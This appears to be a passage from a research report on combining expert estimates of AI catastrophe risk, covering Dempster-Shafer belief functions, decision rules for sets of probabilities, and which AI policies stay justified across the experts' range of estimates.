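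A third of the ranges covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1. Experts set the lower probability at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. Kriegler and colleagues think this option reduced a common bias toward assigning an event a substantial probability just because someone asks about it. An expert could express concern with the upper probability and doubt with the lower one.

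They combined the ranges by averaging the lower probabilities and the upper probabilities separately, using only the ranges from the people who knew most about each change. They had also tried other rules, including one of Nau's, and found averaging the most robust against outliers. They doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also let each expert's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share and took the lowest and highest results. The table shows the lower probability of triggering at least one of the five changes.

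| Warming relative to 2000 | Equal weights | Weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper probabilities were close to 100% in almost every case, so they gave policymakers very little information. The lower ones were informative, because even the most cautious calculation gave at least a 16% chance of a major change under medium warming. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues.

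Varying the weights could also work for panels on AI risk. If an even number of experts each give one probability, and each expert's weight can vary from zero to twice an equal share, the range runs from the mean of the lowest half to the mean of the highest half. The panel of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts would keep its full range of 0.12% to 20%. If 1,000 people say 5% and one says 99%, the upper bound is 5.2%, whereas the hull's upper bound is 99%. The median and mean of the AI Impacts survey imply a lower bound below 5% and an upper bound between 27% and 32%. The method still violates external Bayesianity, because updating changes the experts' weights and can push them past the limit.

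Lam and Majszak (2022) report that papers on climate tipping points very often rely on this elicitation or a companion study. Kriegler and colleagues had warned that the opinions they collected were specific to the time of the elicitation. The same caution applies to surveys about AI.

### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a different way to represent partial ignorance. In Dempster-Shafer theory, evidence can support a set of outcomes without favouring any one of them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, start from a mass function *m*, which assigns non-negative numbers to sets of outcomes. The numbers sum to one, and the empty set gets zero. The mass on a set is the share of the evidence that supports the set but no smaller part of it. Then

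Belief(A) = the sum of *m*(B) over all sets B contained in A,

Plausibility(A) = the sum of *m*(B) over all sets B that overlap A.

Plausibility is also one minus the Belief in the opposite event. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates both with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too.

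Lohn's brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers ask experts to give a probability of catastrophe and to say how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers give a triplet (C, N, I) that sums to one, where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I.

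Suppose two experts give catastrophe 15% and 20% and assign nothing to ignorance, so their triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). Dempster's rule multiplies each mass of one expert by each mass of the other and assigns the product to the outcomes that the two sets share. The experts agree on catastrophe with a mass of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other supports no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Ron Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

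The results depend even more on assumptions about the rest of each expert's opinion. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance, Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks the experts are only 30% reliable and therefore multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a geometric pool of the triplets.

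| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
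| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The 4.2% result is below both experts' estimates because Dempster's rule is the same as multiplicative pooling from a prior of 50% when neither expert assigns any mass to ignorance. With a prior of 1%, multiplicative pooling would give 81%.

Neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's preserves unanimity. If two experts who assign no mass to ignorance both say 10%, Dempster's rule gives 1.2% and Yager's gives a range of 1% to 19%. For twenty such experts who all say 5%, Yager's rule gives a Belief of practically zero and a Plausibility of 64%. The rule treats a panel in complete agreement as very uncertain, because each expert's 5% conflicts with the others' 95%.

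Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxical results, that none is always best, and that experts have less practice with Belief than with probability. The brief mainly aims to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and its two extra questions could do that even without a good combination rule.

### The same Belief at 0.1% and at 25%

The brief also suggests that people with very different probabilities may agree about the evidence for catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn converts triplets to probabilities with the formula

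*p* = C / (C + N),

which leaves out ignorance. The sceptics could then have the triplet (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned experts (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). Both have a Belief of 0.05%. They differ in how strong they find the case against catastrophe and in how much they think nobody knows.

This is only a possibility. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments point to different levels of Belief.

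The formula is also questionable when ignorance is large. It turns the triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) into 25%, although someone with that triplet admits to knowing almost nothing. The statistician Philippe Smets proposed a different conversion, the pignistic rule, which divides the mass on each set equally among the outcomes in it (Denœux, 2007, *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*). Here it gives 0.001 + 0.996 / 2, or 49.9%. A footnote in Lohn's brief describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but combining the triplet with such a prior by Dempster's rule also gives about 50%, not the formula's 25%.

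Lohn's formula makes good sense for the die, but less for AI risk. One of the die's three visible sides has a star, and if they are a fair sample of all six, 1/3 is a natural estimate. The arguments about AI that people have thought of so far are not a random sample of all the relevant considerations, so a ratio of 1 to 3 among them is little evidence about the rest.

The pignistic rule has its own weakness because its result depends on how one divides the outcomes. If extinction and permanent disempowerment count as separate outcomes, the rule divides ignorance three ways, and the same triplet gives a 66.5% probability of some kind of catastrophe.

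Under the pignistic rule, the two triplets with equal Belief would correspond to probabilities of 25% and 50% instead of 0.1% and 25%. The groups could still have probabilities of 0.1% and 25% and share a Belief of 0.05%, but their triplets would be (0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001) for the sceptics and (0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499) for the concerned. The sceptics would then be almost certain that no catastrophe is coming, whereas in Lohn's version they are half ignorant. Lohn's general point therefore still holds, but one cannot work out what the groups disagree about from two probabilities alone.

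### Experts who have read the same papers

Dempster's rule assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. Dempster, whom Denœux quotes, excluded "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences". AI researchers who have read the same papers have such overlapping experiences. Suppose ten of them each have a Belief of 10% in catastrophe because of one paper, and leave the other 90% uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, because it counts the same paper as ten independent pieces of evidence.

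Denœux's "cautious rule" is meant for overlapping evidence and leaves an opinion unchanged when someone repeats it. In this example it gives 10%. If one person's Belief is 15% and another's is 20%, and both assign the rest to ignorance, it gives 20%, while Dempster's rule gives 32%. The cautious rule requires every expert to assign some weight to ignorance, so it doesn't apply to people who gave only a single probability.

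Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for shared evidence partly because it has external Bayesianity, which the brief explains as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. This report uses the term for a different condition, which concerns pooling opinions and updating them on shared evidence. Order does matter when equal-weight logarithmic pooling adds experts one at a time. Pooling A with B and then adding C gives C half the weight, while pooling A with C and then adding B gives B half the weight.

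When the experts have some ignorance, logarithmic pooling of triplets is also not externally Bayesian in the proper sense. For example, two experts might hold the triplets (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and receive shared evidence with a mass of 0.5 on catastrophe and 0.5 on ignorance. Pooling first and then updating by Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of 57.1%, while updating first and then pooling gives 62.5%.

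Dempster's rule also works badly when experts strongly disagree. In a 1984 counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson retell, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The only diagnosis both allow is a tumour, with a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, so Belief in a tumour becomes 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule counts that 0.9999 as ignorance instead, which leaves Belief in a tumour at 0.01%.

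The counterexample depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's main diagnosis. If both were infallible about what they exclude, a tumour would be the only possibility left, and multiplicative pooling gives the same answer. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, Belief in a tumour under Dempster's rule drops from 100% to 1.5%. R Project's *Zadeh Example* remodels the two opinions differently and finds a Plausibility of only 1.9% for a tumour. The example is therefore a better argument against taking experts' zeros literally than against the rule. But without an allowance for error, a single 0% in a survey of AI risk would force the combined Belief in catastrophe to zero, just as it does in a geometric pool.

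### When Belief and Plausibility bound a credal set

A single mass function always corresponds to a credal set, which contains every probability function you can get by dividing the mass on each set of outcomes among its members. Across these functions, the lowest probability of an event is its Belief and the highest is its Plausibility. For a yes-or-no question, every range also corresponds to a triplet, so the range from 0.12% to 20% represents the same opinion as (0.0012, 0.80, 0.1988).

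With three or more outcomes, some credal sets have bounds that no mass function can reproduce. Suppose each of three experts rules out a different outcome and gives the other two 50% each. Each individual outcome then has a lower probability of zero, and each pair has a lower probability of 50%. A mass function with these Beliefs would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

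Combining opinions can also give a result that doesn't match the hull of the experts' opinions. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for the two experts whose hull runs from 15% to 20%. Yager's rule always gives a range that contains the estimates of experts who express no ignorance, but the range can be much wider than the hull, as with the twenty experts who all said 5%.

Updating causes a similar mismatch. Conditioning on the five-to-one finding moved the two-group range to 0.60–55.6%. Shafer's approach represents such evidence as a mass of 0.8 on catastrophe and 0.2 on ignorance. Combining it with the triplet for the range by Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 44.5% and a Plausibility of 55.6%. The upper bound is the same, but the lower bound is far above the 0.60% that a sceptic who started at 0.12% would reach by conditioning.

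A panel can use Lohn's questions without Dempster's or Yager's rule. An expert who reports C and N gives a range from C to 1 − N, and an analyst can take the convex hull of these ranges or average them as Kriegler and colleagues did. The hull would combine each expert's uncertainty with the differences between experts, and publishing the individual ranges would let readers tell the two apart.

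## Choosing an action when the probability is a set

A government that has a panel's range of 0.12% to 20% still has to decide what to do. The standard advice for a single probability is to choose the act with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. But with a set of probabilities, each act has a range of expected losses, and these ranges often overlap. There are several rules for choosing in this situation, and people who accept the same set can reach opposite decisions by using different rules.

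### Three policies

Suppose a government has three options for a powerful AI system. A catastrophe would cost 100 units, and *p* is its probability if the government does nothing. Proceeding costs nothing in itself. A safeguard costs 2 units and halves the probability. Halting the project costs 9 units and removes the risk. The expected losses are therefore

proceed: 100*p*, safeguard: 2 + 50*p*, halt: 9.

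Proceeding is best if *p* is below 4%, the safeguard is best from 4% to 14%, and halting is best above 14%. These numbers are invented, and the example is unrealistically simple because everyone agrees about everything except *p*.

With a linear pool of the two groups' probabilities (10.1%), the safeguard has the lowest expected loss, at 7.0 compared with 9 for halting and 10.1 for proceeding. With a geometric pool (1.7%), proceeding has the lowest expected loss. The sceptics would proceed and the concerned experts would halt, but both groups rank the safeguard second.

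| Policy | Expected loss at 0.12% | Expected loss at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.12 | 20 | 11 |
| Safeguard | 2.06 | 12 | 3 |
| Halt | 9 | 9 | 8.9 |

### Rules that pick one policy

Gamma-maximin, named for the Γ that statisticians often write for the set of probabilities, chooses the act whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected losses are 20, 12 and 9, so it chooses halting. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes this rule as the best one can do in a game against an opponent who chooses the probability to hurt us. That is a strange way to think about AI risk, since nobody sets the true level of risk after seeing our policy. The opposite rule, gamma-maximax, chooses the act with the lowest best-case expected loss, which is proceeding.

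A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each act's worst and best expected losses and selects the act with the lowest average. With equal weights, the averages are 10.06 for proceeding, 7.03 for the safeguard and 9 for halting, so it selects the safeguard. It would select proceeding if the worst case had less than about 20% of the weight, and halting if the worst case had more than about 70%.

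Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret across the set of probabilities is smallest. An act's regret at a given value of *p* is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any available act at that value. Unlike the regret in Elkin's condition, this includes losses from failing to act. If *p* is 20%, proceeding has an expected loss of 20 and halting has an expected loss of 9, so the regret of proceeding is 11. The safeguard's largest regret is 3, lower than that of any other act, so the rule picks it.

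Under minimax regret, the choice between two acts can depend on whether a third is available, even if the third would not be chosen. Suppose the range were 0% to 30%. The largest regrets would be 21 for proceeding, 8 for the safeguard and 9 for halting, so the rule would pick the safeguard. If a new law then banned proceeding, the largest regret for halting, which occurs at 0%, would fall from 9 to 7. The safeguard's would stay at 8, so the government would switch to halting. Economists usually regard such a switch as irrational, but Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that a robust choice can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions, because what counts as a safe compromise depends on the extremes it lies between.

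### Point estimates in disguise

Some of these rules amount to picking a single probability. In the three-policy example, each act's expected loss either rises with *p* or stays the same. The worst case for every act is therefore *p* = 20%, so someone who uses gamma-maximin acts like a concerned expert, while someone who uses gamma-maximax acts like a sceptic. The Hurwicz rule with equal weights gives the same choices as a probability of 10.06%, which is the linear pool. A regulator might keep the whole range because neither group believes that average, but using this Hurwicz rule would lead to the same choices as the average.

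With other options, gamma-maximin can make a choice that is not best under any single probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The probability of some event is between 25% and 75%, and you can choose a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, a ticket that pays one dollar if it doesn't, or 40 cents. Gamma-maximin values the first ticket using the 25% probability and the second using the 75% probability. Each ticket is then worth 25 cents, so the rule picks the 40 cents. But under every probability in the set, at least one of the tickets is worth 50 cents or more.

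When there are only two acts and one yes-or-no event, minimax regret chooses the same act as maximizing expected utility at the midpoint of the probability range. This equivalence no longer holds with three acts, and no single probability could explain the switch from the safeguard to halting.

Pricing bets at the midpoint of each range can produce prices that match no single probability function. Elga (2012) acknowledges this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, after a correction by the philosopher Sarah Moss. For example, the three experts each gave 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, so every outcome has a range of 10% to 80% and a midpoint of 45%. Someone who priced $1 tickets at the midpoints would pay $1.35 for one ticket on each outcome and lose 35 cents whatever happened, because exactly one ticket would pay out.

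### Rules that only exclude policies

Other rules use the set only to exclude acts and leave the choice among the rest open. E-admissibility (E for "expectation"), which Levi defended, permits an act if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. The range from 0.12% to 20% includes values below 4%, between 4% and 14%, and above 14%, so this rule permits all three policies.

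Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an act only if a single rival has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, but can disagree when there are more. Suppose the government could also introduce a strict licence that costs 7 units and removes four fifths of the risk, for an expected loss of 7 + 20*p*. The safeguard beats the licence below 16.7% and halting beats it above 10%, so the licence is never the best policy and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it because no single rival beats it across the whole set. The licence beats halting below 10%, the safeguard above 16.7% and proceeding above 8.75%.

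Troffaes gives a reason to side with E-admissibility in such cases. If the government chose the safeguard with a probability of 40% and halting with a probability of 60%, its expected loss would be

0.4(2 + 50*p*) + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 + 20*p*,

which is 0.8 units less than the licence's at every value of *p*. Schervish and colleagues prove that this is no accident. If the set is convex and includes its endpoints, any act that is never best loses throughout to some random choice among acts that are sometimes best. This is a good argument where people can randomise, though few governments would choose an AI policy by lottery.

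Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, prefers maximality, partly because E-admissibility makes the comparison between two acts depend on which other acts are available. E-admissibility would permit the licence if any one of the other policies were the only alternative, but not when all four policies are available. Mogensen also objects that E-admissibility forbids the common preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn, but Levi lets a different member of the set justify each choice.

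E-admissibility is also the only rule here that depends on whether the set includes the averages between the endpoints, since the other rules depend only on the endpoints. If the set holds just the two endpoints, proceeding is best under one and halting is best under the other, so E-admissibility rules out the safeguard, even though both groups rank it second. No lottery between proceeding and halting can match the safeguard at both endpoints, because the lottery would have to choose proceeding at least 78% of the time to match it at 0.12% and at most 27% of the time to match it at 20%.

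Interval dominance is more permissive than maximality. It excludes an option only if that option's best expected loss is worse than another option's worst. Consider a voluntary code that costs 1 unit and removes 4% of the risk, for an expected loss of 1 + 96*p*. Maximality excludes the code because proceeding is better at every value in the range. Interval dominance keeps it because the code's best expected loss is 1.1 and no other option has a worst case below 9. Keeping an option that is worse than another at every value is hard to defend as a final answer. Troffaes recommends interval dominance as a quick first filter when there are many options, since it needs only two calculations per option instead of a comparison of every pair.

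| Rule | Choice among all five policies | Equivalent single probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Halt | 20% in this example |
| Gamma-maximax | Proceed | 0.12% in this example |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Safeguard | 10.06% in this example |
| Minimax regret | Safeguard | The midpoint, but only with two options |
| E-admissibility, convex set | Proceed, safeguard or halt | None |
| Maximality | Proceed, safeguard, licence or halt | None |
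| Interval dominance | Any of the five | None |

An advantage of the last three rules, which Troffaes emphasises, is that as the set of probabilities shrinks, the set of permitted acts can shrink but never grow. If research narrowed the range to 5–12%, E-admissibility and maximality would both permit only the safeguard. Gamma-maximin and gamma-maximax usually pick one act even in complete ignorance, so their recommendations don't show how much anyone knows.

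### Elga's pair of bets

The best-known objection to sets of probabilities concerns sequences of choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for a claim H runs from 10% to 80%. They care only about money and know in advance that they will receive two offers, one right after the other.

- Bet A: lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
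- Bet B: win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Taking only one can be reasonable, but refusing both means giving up a certain $5. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%. For the person with the range, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Both ranges include negative values, so E-admissibility and maximality permit refusing each bet, and therefore permit refusing both.

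A similar problem arises with the three policies. Suppose the government decides separately about two companies whose systems carry the same risk *p*, and the losses add up. E-admissibility permits it to proceed with one company and halt the other, which gives a total expected loss of 100*p* + 9. Requiring the safeguard for both would give 2(2 + 50*p*), or 100*p* + 4. The expected loss of the inconsistent policy is therefore 5 units higher, whatever the true risk is.

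Elga considers several ways to avoid the mistake and rejects them all. One is to bet using the midpoint of the range, but it would be odd for evidence that doesn't justify an exact probability to justify exact betting odds. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so that you then want bet B. But refusing a bet doesn't give you evidence about the outcome, just as putting on a rain poncho doesn't give you evidence that it will rain.

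A third suggestion is that someone who refuses bet A should plan to accept bet B and stick to the plan, or that refusing both is irrational as a sequence even though each refusal is fine on its own. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She can rationally refuse bet B if it is the only offer. Refusing it has the same consequences if she has already turned down bet A, so Elga sees no reason why refusing would then be irrational.

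Elga has since conceded that the argument fails against gamma-maximin if people think ahead. They can foresee that if they take bet A, they will also take bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5. If they refuse bet A, they will refuse bet B too, because the worst expected value of bet B alone is −$7.50. They are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so they take bet A.

Defenders of the permissive rules have other replies. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that similar reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion. Also, the rules permit a person to refuse both bets but don't require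 it, and a sensible person will see that accepting both guarantees $5.

In practice, a government can answer the objection by comparing whole plans. Proceeding with one company and halting the other is worse than choosing safeguards for both at every value of *p*, so E-admissibility and maximality both exclude that plan if the government considers the two cases together. Elga's reply about Sally is less persuasive here, because a regulator who handles both cases is responsible for the combined result. The objection is more serious when different agencies decide the two cases, or when a government cannot foresee the second choice while making the first.

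### Paying not to know

Gamma-maximin succeeds with Elga's bets, but it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. This can happen in the dilation example, where either report from the anonymous source widens an agreed 50% chance that the AI model passed its safety test to a range of 10–90%.

Suppose you can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the model passed. Before the report, the ticket has an expected gain of 10 cents under every member of the set, so you should buy it. After the report, its lowest expected payout is 10 cents, which is less than the price, so under gamma-maximin you should refuse it. If you will hear the report before you can buy, you know in advance that you will refuse the ticket and gain nothing. You should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 cents extra to buy the ticket before the report or to prevent the report.

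This is strange because nobody who held just one of the probabilities in the set would pay to avoid the report. Someone who thinks the source is truthful with a probability of 90% would buy after a reported pass and refuse after a reported failure, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (90 − 40) = 25 cents, which is 15 cents more than buying without the report. Someone at 10% would do the reverse and gain just as much. For someone at 50%, the report would not change the expected gain. The philosopher I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Roughly, someone with a single probability function never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

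One remedy is to decide, before seeing the report, to buy the ticket regardless of the result. That plan's worst expected gain is 10 cents, which is higher than any other plan's. But gamma-maximin recommends refusing the ticket once the report is in, so the remedy works only for people who can hold themselves to the plan.

The other rules do better in this example. Under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, the ticket is worth 50 cents after the report, so the rule favors buying it. Minimax regret also favors buying, because the largest regret is 30 cents for buying and 50 cents for refusing. Maximality and E-admissibility permit buying but don't require it, so someone using them might still reasonably worry about what they will do after the report. Mogensen reports that Bradley and Steele found the same contrast between gamma-maximin, which can require paying to avoid free information, and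 maximality, which only permits it.

A regulator who refuses to look at test results is much more worrying than a gambler who avoids a tip. The problem is probably rare in practice, because it requires a test that widens everyone's range of probabilities whatever the result, and most safety tests don't do that. But a regulator who follows gamma-maximin cannot assume that more evidence will always help.

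### When almost everything is permissible

The permissive rules have the opposite weakness. If the set is wide, they may exclude hardly any options, and the philosopher Jon Williamson has objected that this leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people adopted sets of probabilities partly to represent options they cannot compare, so it is no surprise that the rules leave some options unranked.

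The rules also don't cause paralysis, since they permit several acts and the government can choose any of them. Nor do they favour doing nothing, because proceeding has to meet the same standard as the other two policies. But the choice can be insensitive to clear improvements. Suppose the loss from halting fell from 9 units to 8. Everybody would welcome this, but E-admissibility would still permit all three policies. If the government had been exactly indifferent between them, any such improvement to one policy would have made that policy the best choice.

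Mogensen thinks the problem is much more general, and arises even when one charity seems clearly better than another. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an average "wish" for a seriously ill child, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. But saving lives also affects population size, economic growth and the environment, which affect the distant future in ways nobody can predict. If the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a minute change in the risk of human extinction would outweigh the direct benefits. Mogensen suggests that a reasonable set of probabilities will include at least one that favours Make-A-Wish, in which case maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer saving lives. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

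Mogensen admits that nobody can prove that a rational person's set must be so wide, so he relies on intuition. That intuition is plausible for the remote effects of a donation, but less obviously right for AI risk, where the catastrophe is the main long-term effect and the policies aim directly at preventing it. The three-policy example avoids cluelessness by assuming that all the experts agree the safeguard halves the risk. If one expert thought the safeguard raised the risk by a fifth, perhaps because it drove development to more careless companies, that expert would rank proceeding above the safeguard at any value of *p*.

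A single dissenter can therefore change what the permissive rules allow. With a range of 5–12%, they permit only the safeguard, but adding one expert at 3% makes proceeding permissible too. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a related objection to maximality. Maximality's verdict may depend on the most extreme probability functions, but whether to include them is somewhat arbitrary because no sharp line separates plausible functions from implausible ones.

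One can add a second rule to choose among the permitted acts. Levi first found the E-admissible acts and then compared them on other grounds, such as how bad their worst cases are. In the three-policy example, comparing worst expected losses selects halting, as gamma-maximin does. The two-step method improves on gamma-maximin alone because it cannot select an act that is not best under any probability in the set, such as the sure 40 cents in the ticket example. But for the three policies, the final choice comes from the preference for caution and does not depend on how many experts hold each view.

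### Larger sets for higher stakes

The rules so far use the same set for every decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) proposes that the more is at stake, the more confident we should be in a probability judgement before relying on it. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) argues that it would be pedantic to demand great confidence for a trivial decision and irresponsible to act on a hunch when many lives are at stake.

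Hill replaces the single set with a series of nested sets. A person has little confidence in a judgement that holds throughout a small set but not in the larger ones. A function that Hill calls the "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes, and the decision-maker then applies a rule such as gamma-maximin or maximality to that set. Suppose a panel's sets are 1–3%, 0.5–10% and 0.12–20%, and the three policies keep their relative costs while a unit grows from a thousand dollars to a trillion.

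| Stakes | Set | Gamma-maximin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–3% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Medium | 0.5–10% | Safeguard | Proceed or safeguard |
| High | 0.12–20% | Halt | Proceed, safeguard or halt |

Hill's version of gamma-maximin is less extreme than the ordinary rule because it lets people use a smaller set of probabilities, or even a single probability, when the stakes are small. Someone who knows nothing about an urn may refuse to bet a billion dollars on the colour of the next ball, but the ordinary rule would make them equally cautious with one dollar.

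The proposal requires giving up the assumption that betting odds are the same at all stakes. In Hill's example, an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the next ball is black, but much more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar. That seems reasonable, and Hill shows that betting this way doesn't expose anyone to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

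The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already makes the kind of graded judgements that this approach needs. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025), a talk on climate policy, cites the IPCC's assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The IPCC has high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A panel on AI could report its probabilities in the same way, but it would have to agree on which opinions belong in the inner sets. Hill suggests imagining a scientific community with its leading researchers at the centre and everyone else in wider circles around them, but sceptics and concerned experts would disagree about who belongs at the centre.

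Even if they agreed, Hill's approach would help least with existential risk. Because no decision has higher stakes, the government would have to use the widest set and would still have to choose a rule. If it chose maximality, it would get less guidance as the stakes rose, and all three policies would be permissible for existential risk. The approach is more useful for the many smaller decisions about AI, such as whether to fund another safety test, where a government can reasonably act on a narrower range than the whole panel's.

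## AI policies that hold up at every probability in the range

With a range of 0.12% to 20%, E-admissibility and maximality permit a government to proceed, add a safeguard or halt. Some measures may still beat doing nothing whichever experts are right, and the government could adopt those before anyone settles how large the risk is. Whether a measure meets this standard depends largely on its cost.

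### The lowest estimate sets the budget

Suppose again that a catastrophe costs 100 units. A policy costs *k* units and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*p* and the policy has an expected loss of *k* + 100(1 − *r*)*p*. The policy is therefore better when

*k* < 100*rp*.

The right-hand side is smallest when *p* is smallest, so to beat inaction at every probability in the set, the policy must cost less than 100 times *r* times the lower probability. In the two-group example, a policy that halves the risk must cost less than 100 × 0.5 × 0.0012, or 0.06 units.

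| Probability used | Most that halving the risk can cost |
|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% | 0.06 units |
| Geometric pool, 1.7% | 0.85 units |
| Linear pool, 10.1% | 5.0 units |
| Concerned experts, 20% | 10 units |

The safeguard in the three-policy example costs 2 units, about 33 times too much. Halting costs 9 units, and its limit is 0.12.

If any expert puts the risk at zero, preventing catastrophe can't by itself justify a policy at every probability in the range. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave that answer, so a government that required its policies to hold up at every respondent's estimate would have to justify each one by its other benefits.

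The formula also assumes that everyone agrees about *r*. If they don't, the limit is the smallest value of *r* times *p* held by any member, who may be one of the concerned experts. Suppose the concerned experts think a safeguard would remove only a thousandth of the risk because a superhuman system would get around it. Their limit is then 0.02 units, a third of the sceptics' limit if the sceptics think the safeguard halves the risk. If any member thinks the policy would make catastrophe more likely, no cost is low enough for every member to accept it.

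Even a limit of 0.06 units can be a great deal of money. Suppose the US government values each of 340 million lives at $10 million, close to the figures its agencies use for safety rules. Losing all of them would cost $3,400 trillion, and 0.06 units would be about $2 trillion, or $28 billion a year until 2100. A low estimate of the risk can therefore justify quite expensive precautions, unless it is extremely low. At Thorstad's 0.00002%, removing the entire risk would be worth only $680 million.

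### What loosens the limit

Many measures also reduce harms that have nothing to do with human extinction. If *b* is the value of these other benefits, the condition becomes

*k* < *b* + 100*rp*.

A measure whose other benefits exceed its cost passes even for a member who puts the risk of catastrophe at zero, as long as that member doesn't think the measure adds to the risk. If members also disagree about *b*, each has to apply the formula with their own numbers.

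A government can also pay for a cheap measure now and an expensive one only if a warning appears. Suppose it sets up a monitoring system that has a 50% chance of raising an alarm if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if one isn't, and adopts the 2-unit safeguard only after an alarm. The sceptics put the chance that a catastrophe is coming and the alarm sounds at 0.06%, so for them the plan prevents an expected loss of 0.03 units. They put the total chance of an alarm at about 1.06%, so they expect to spend 0.021 units on the safeguard. By their estimate, the monitoring is worth paying for if it costs no more than the difference, which is 0.009 units, or $300 billion on the valuation above.

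The sceptics would reject the safeguard today but accept a plan that might lead to it. The concerned experts would also prefer the plan to doing nothing, since it saves them 4.8 units before the cost of monitoring. But adopting the safeguard immediately would save them 8 units, so they would think the plan far too weak. The plan also works only if the alarm comes early enough for the safeguard to help.

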